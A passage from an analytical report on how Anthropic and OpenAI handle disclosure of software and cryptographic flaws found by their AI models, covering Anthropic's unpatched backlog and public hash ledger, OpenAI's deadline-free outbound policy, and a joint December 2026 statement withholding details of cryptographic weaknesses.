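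### Anthropic's backlog

By November, maintainers had not fixed most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic last updated its public count on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026), and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves an earlier version.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
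| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over five months, Anthropic reported about 21 findings a day, and maintainers fixed about three a day. The share of findings with a patch doubled in that time, but the number without one tripled.

Some of the 4,458 need no patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and warns that these may include false alarms. For the rest, outside security companies first reproduced each finding, which is slower. These companies had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes real flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, so a lack of response, as with Cline, explains only part of the backlog.

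All the reports that Anthropic had made by 22 May reached the 90-day deadline by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, 967 of them would still have been without a patch in November. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws whose deadline had passed. It gave their maintainers 30 more days, after which it plans to publish the reports under the new policy.

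Anthropic did not enforce its 90-day deadline for these flaws, and it is now replacing it with a 30-day deadline. Holding back was understandable, because publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws at once would have helped attackers and overwhelmed maintainers. But a deadline puts pressure on vendors only if they expect it to be enforced. Project Zero has a stronger record of enforcement, since it published 95 flaws without a patch and has documented its few exceptions. Maintainers will be able to judge whether Anthropic's new deadlines are credible by whether it publishes the overdue reports.

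The deadlines also don't cover flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet reported, because the period starts with the report. By 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside companies had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had been reported to maintainers through this process. Some of the remaining 4,100 or so may be duplicates or flaws that Anthropic reported another way, but it says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. If rediscovery is as common as Anthropic believes, these flaws are also at risk, and their maintainers can't start fixing them.

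Anthropic keeps a public ledger so that it can later prove what it knew. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can feasibly work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match. The ledger shows the severity after the report goes out, and names the project only when the disclosure period ends. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November. The ledger makes it harder for Anthropic to change a finding afterwards or quietly drop one, but it doesn't warn users, since they can't tell which software an entry concerns. Its dates are weaker evidence than the hashes, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day an entry appeared.

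Most of the flaws Anthropic has publicly identified are in conventional software such as LibreOffice, the network tool Wireshark and the encryption library wolfSSL. Agent platforms rely on many ordinary libraries, so some of these flaws may affect them indirectly.

### OpenAI's open-ended timetable

OpenAI also expected AI to find many more flaws, but drew the opposite conclusion about deadlines. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) said the company would leave its timetable open by default, because it expected its models to find more complex flaws that would need closer cooperation and more time to fix. The company called this an "intentionally developer-friendly stance".

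OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* of 22 September 2025 sets no publication deadline for flaws the company reports to others. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted with proper care, or if publication is essential to protect people or required by law. It can also inform coordinators or government agencies instead of the public.

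In the 1 March 2027 example, nobody could predict when OpenAI would publish. If the vendor released a patch on day 20, it and OpenAI could agree on a publication date, but if it never released one, OpenAI would have to decide when the delay had become unreasonable. A cooperative maintainer with a difficult flaw would probably prefer this arrangement to Anthropic's. A slow vendor would have much less reason to hurry, and users would have no date by which to expect disclosure.

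The policy also affects who learns of a flaw early. When OpenAI reports one, its staff check whether OpenAI uses the affected software and, if so, involve the appropriate teams. This presumably lets OpenAI protect itself during the embargo, which is natural for a company with its own systems to defend, but other users of the same software don't get that protection. Project Zero normally keeps its reports even from the rest of Google, unless a Google product has the flaw, and declines requests from other affected organisations. It has found that wider sharing leads to leaks and slower patches.

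### The cryptography statement of 5 December 2026

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld far more than either would under its ordinary rules. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies are withholding the names of the algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings.

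They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They stated that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. They also advised everyone to switch to those standards faster, and brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

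An ordinary disclosure deadline would suit this case badly. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no vendor can fix them by correcting a line of code. Organisations have to replace the algorithms, which even these two companies expect to take months. Publishing the methods after 30 days could leave most of the internet exposed. Anthropic's policy permits a longer delay for software that is hard to update and for flaws in a specification.

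The security benefit of withholding the names as well is less clear. With a name, attackers and rival laboratories would know where to point their own models, and Madhavapeddy's test with cohttp suggests that even a small hint can help. But only a few kinds of public-key cryptography are in wide use, and a well-funded group could examine all of them. Withholding the names probably slows such a group less than withholding the methods does.

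Users could act on the warning without the algorithms' names, because the advice is the same whichever ones are affected. The warning was better in this respect than CISA's vague description of the Langflow flaw, which gave administrators little idea what to do. But a company can't replace everything at once, and without the names it can't tell which systems to move first.

The secrecy also caused public confusion and alarm, which none of the agent platform cases did. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of confusing announcements. On Monday, Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical attack against some post-quantum methods. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for an immediate speed-up of the move to post-quantum cryptography, while another government statement that day said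 there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged as investors tried to make sense of the warnings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that some people feared banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

The companies answered some of these fears on Saturday without revealing anything technical. They could have said on Wednesday that the two discoveries were unrelated and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. Johnson notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses only undermine some mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms completely. A general answer would have told attackers little about the method and helped organisations decide how quickly to act.

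The joint statement also leaves unclear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, one company rediscovered within months what the other had found, and a third laboratory could do the same before most organisations have switched. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. They have not set a date for publishing the rest.
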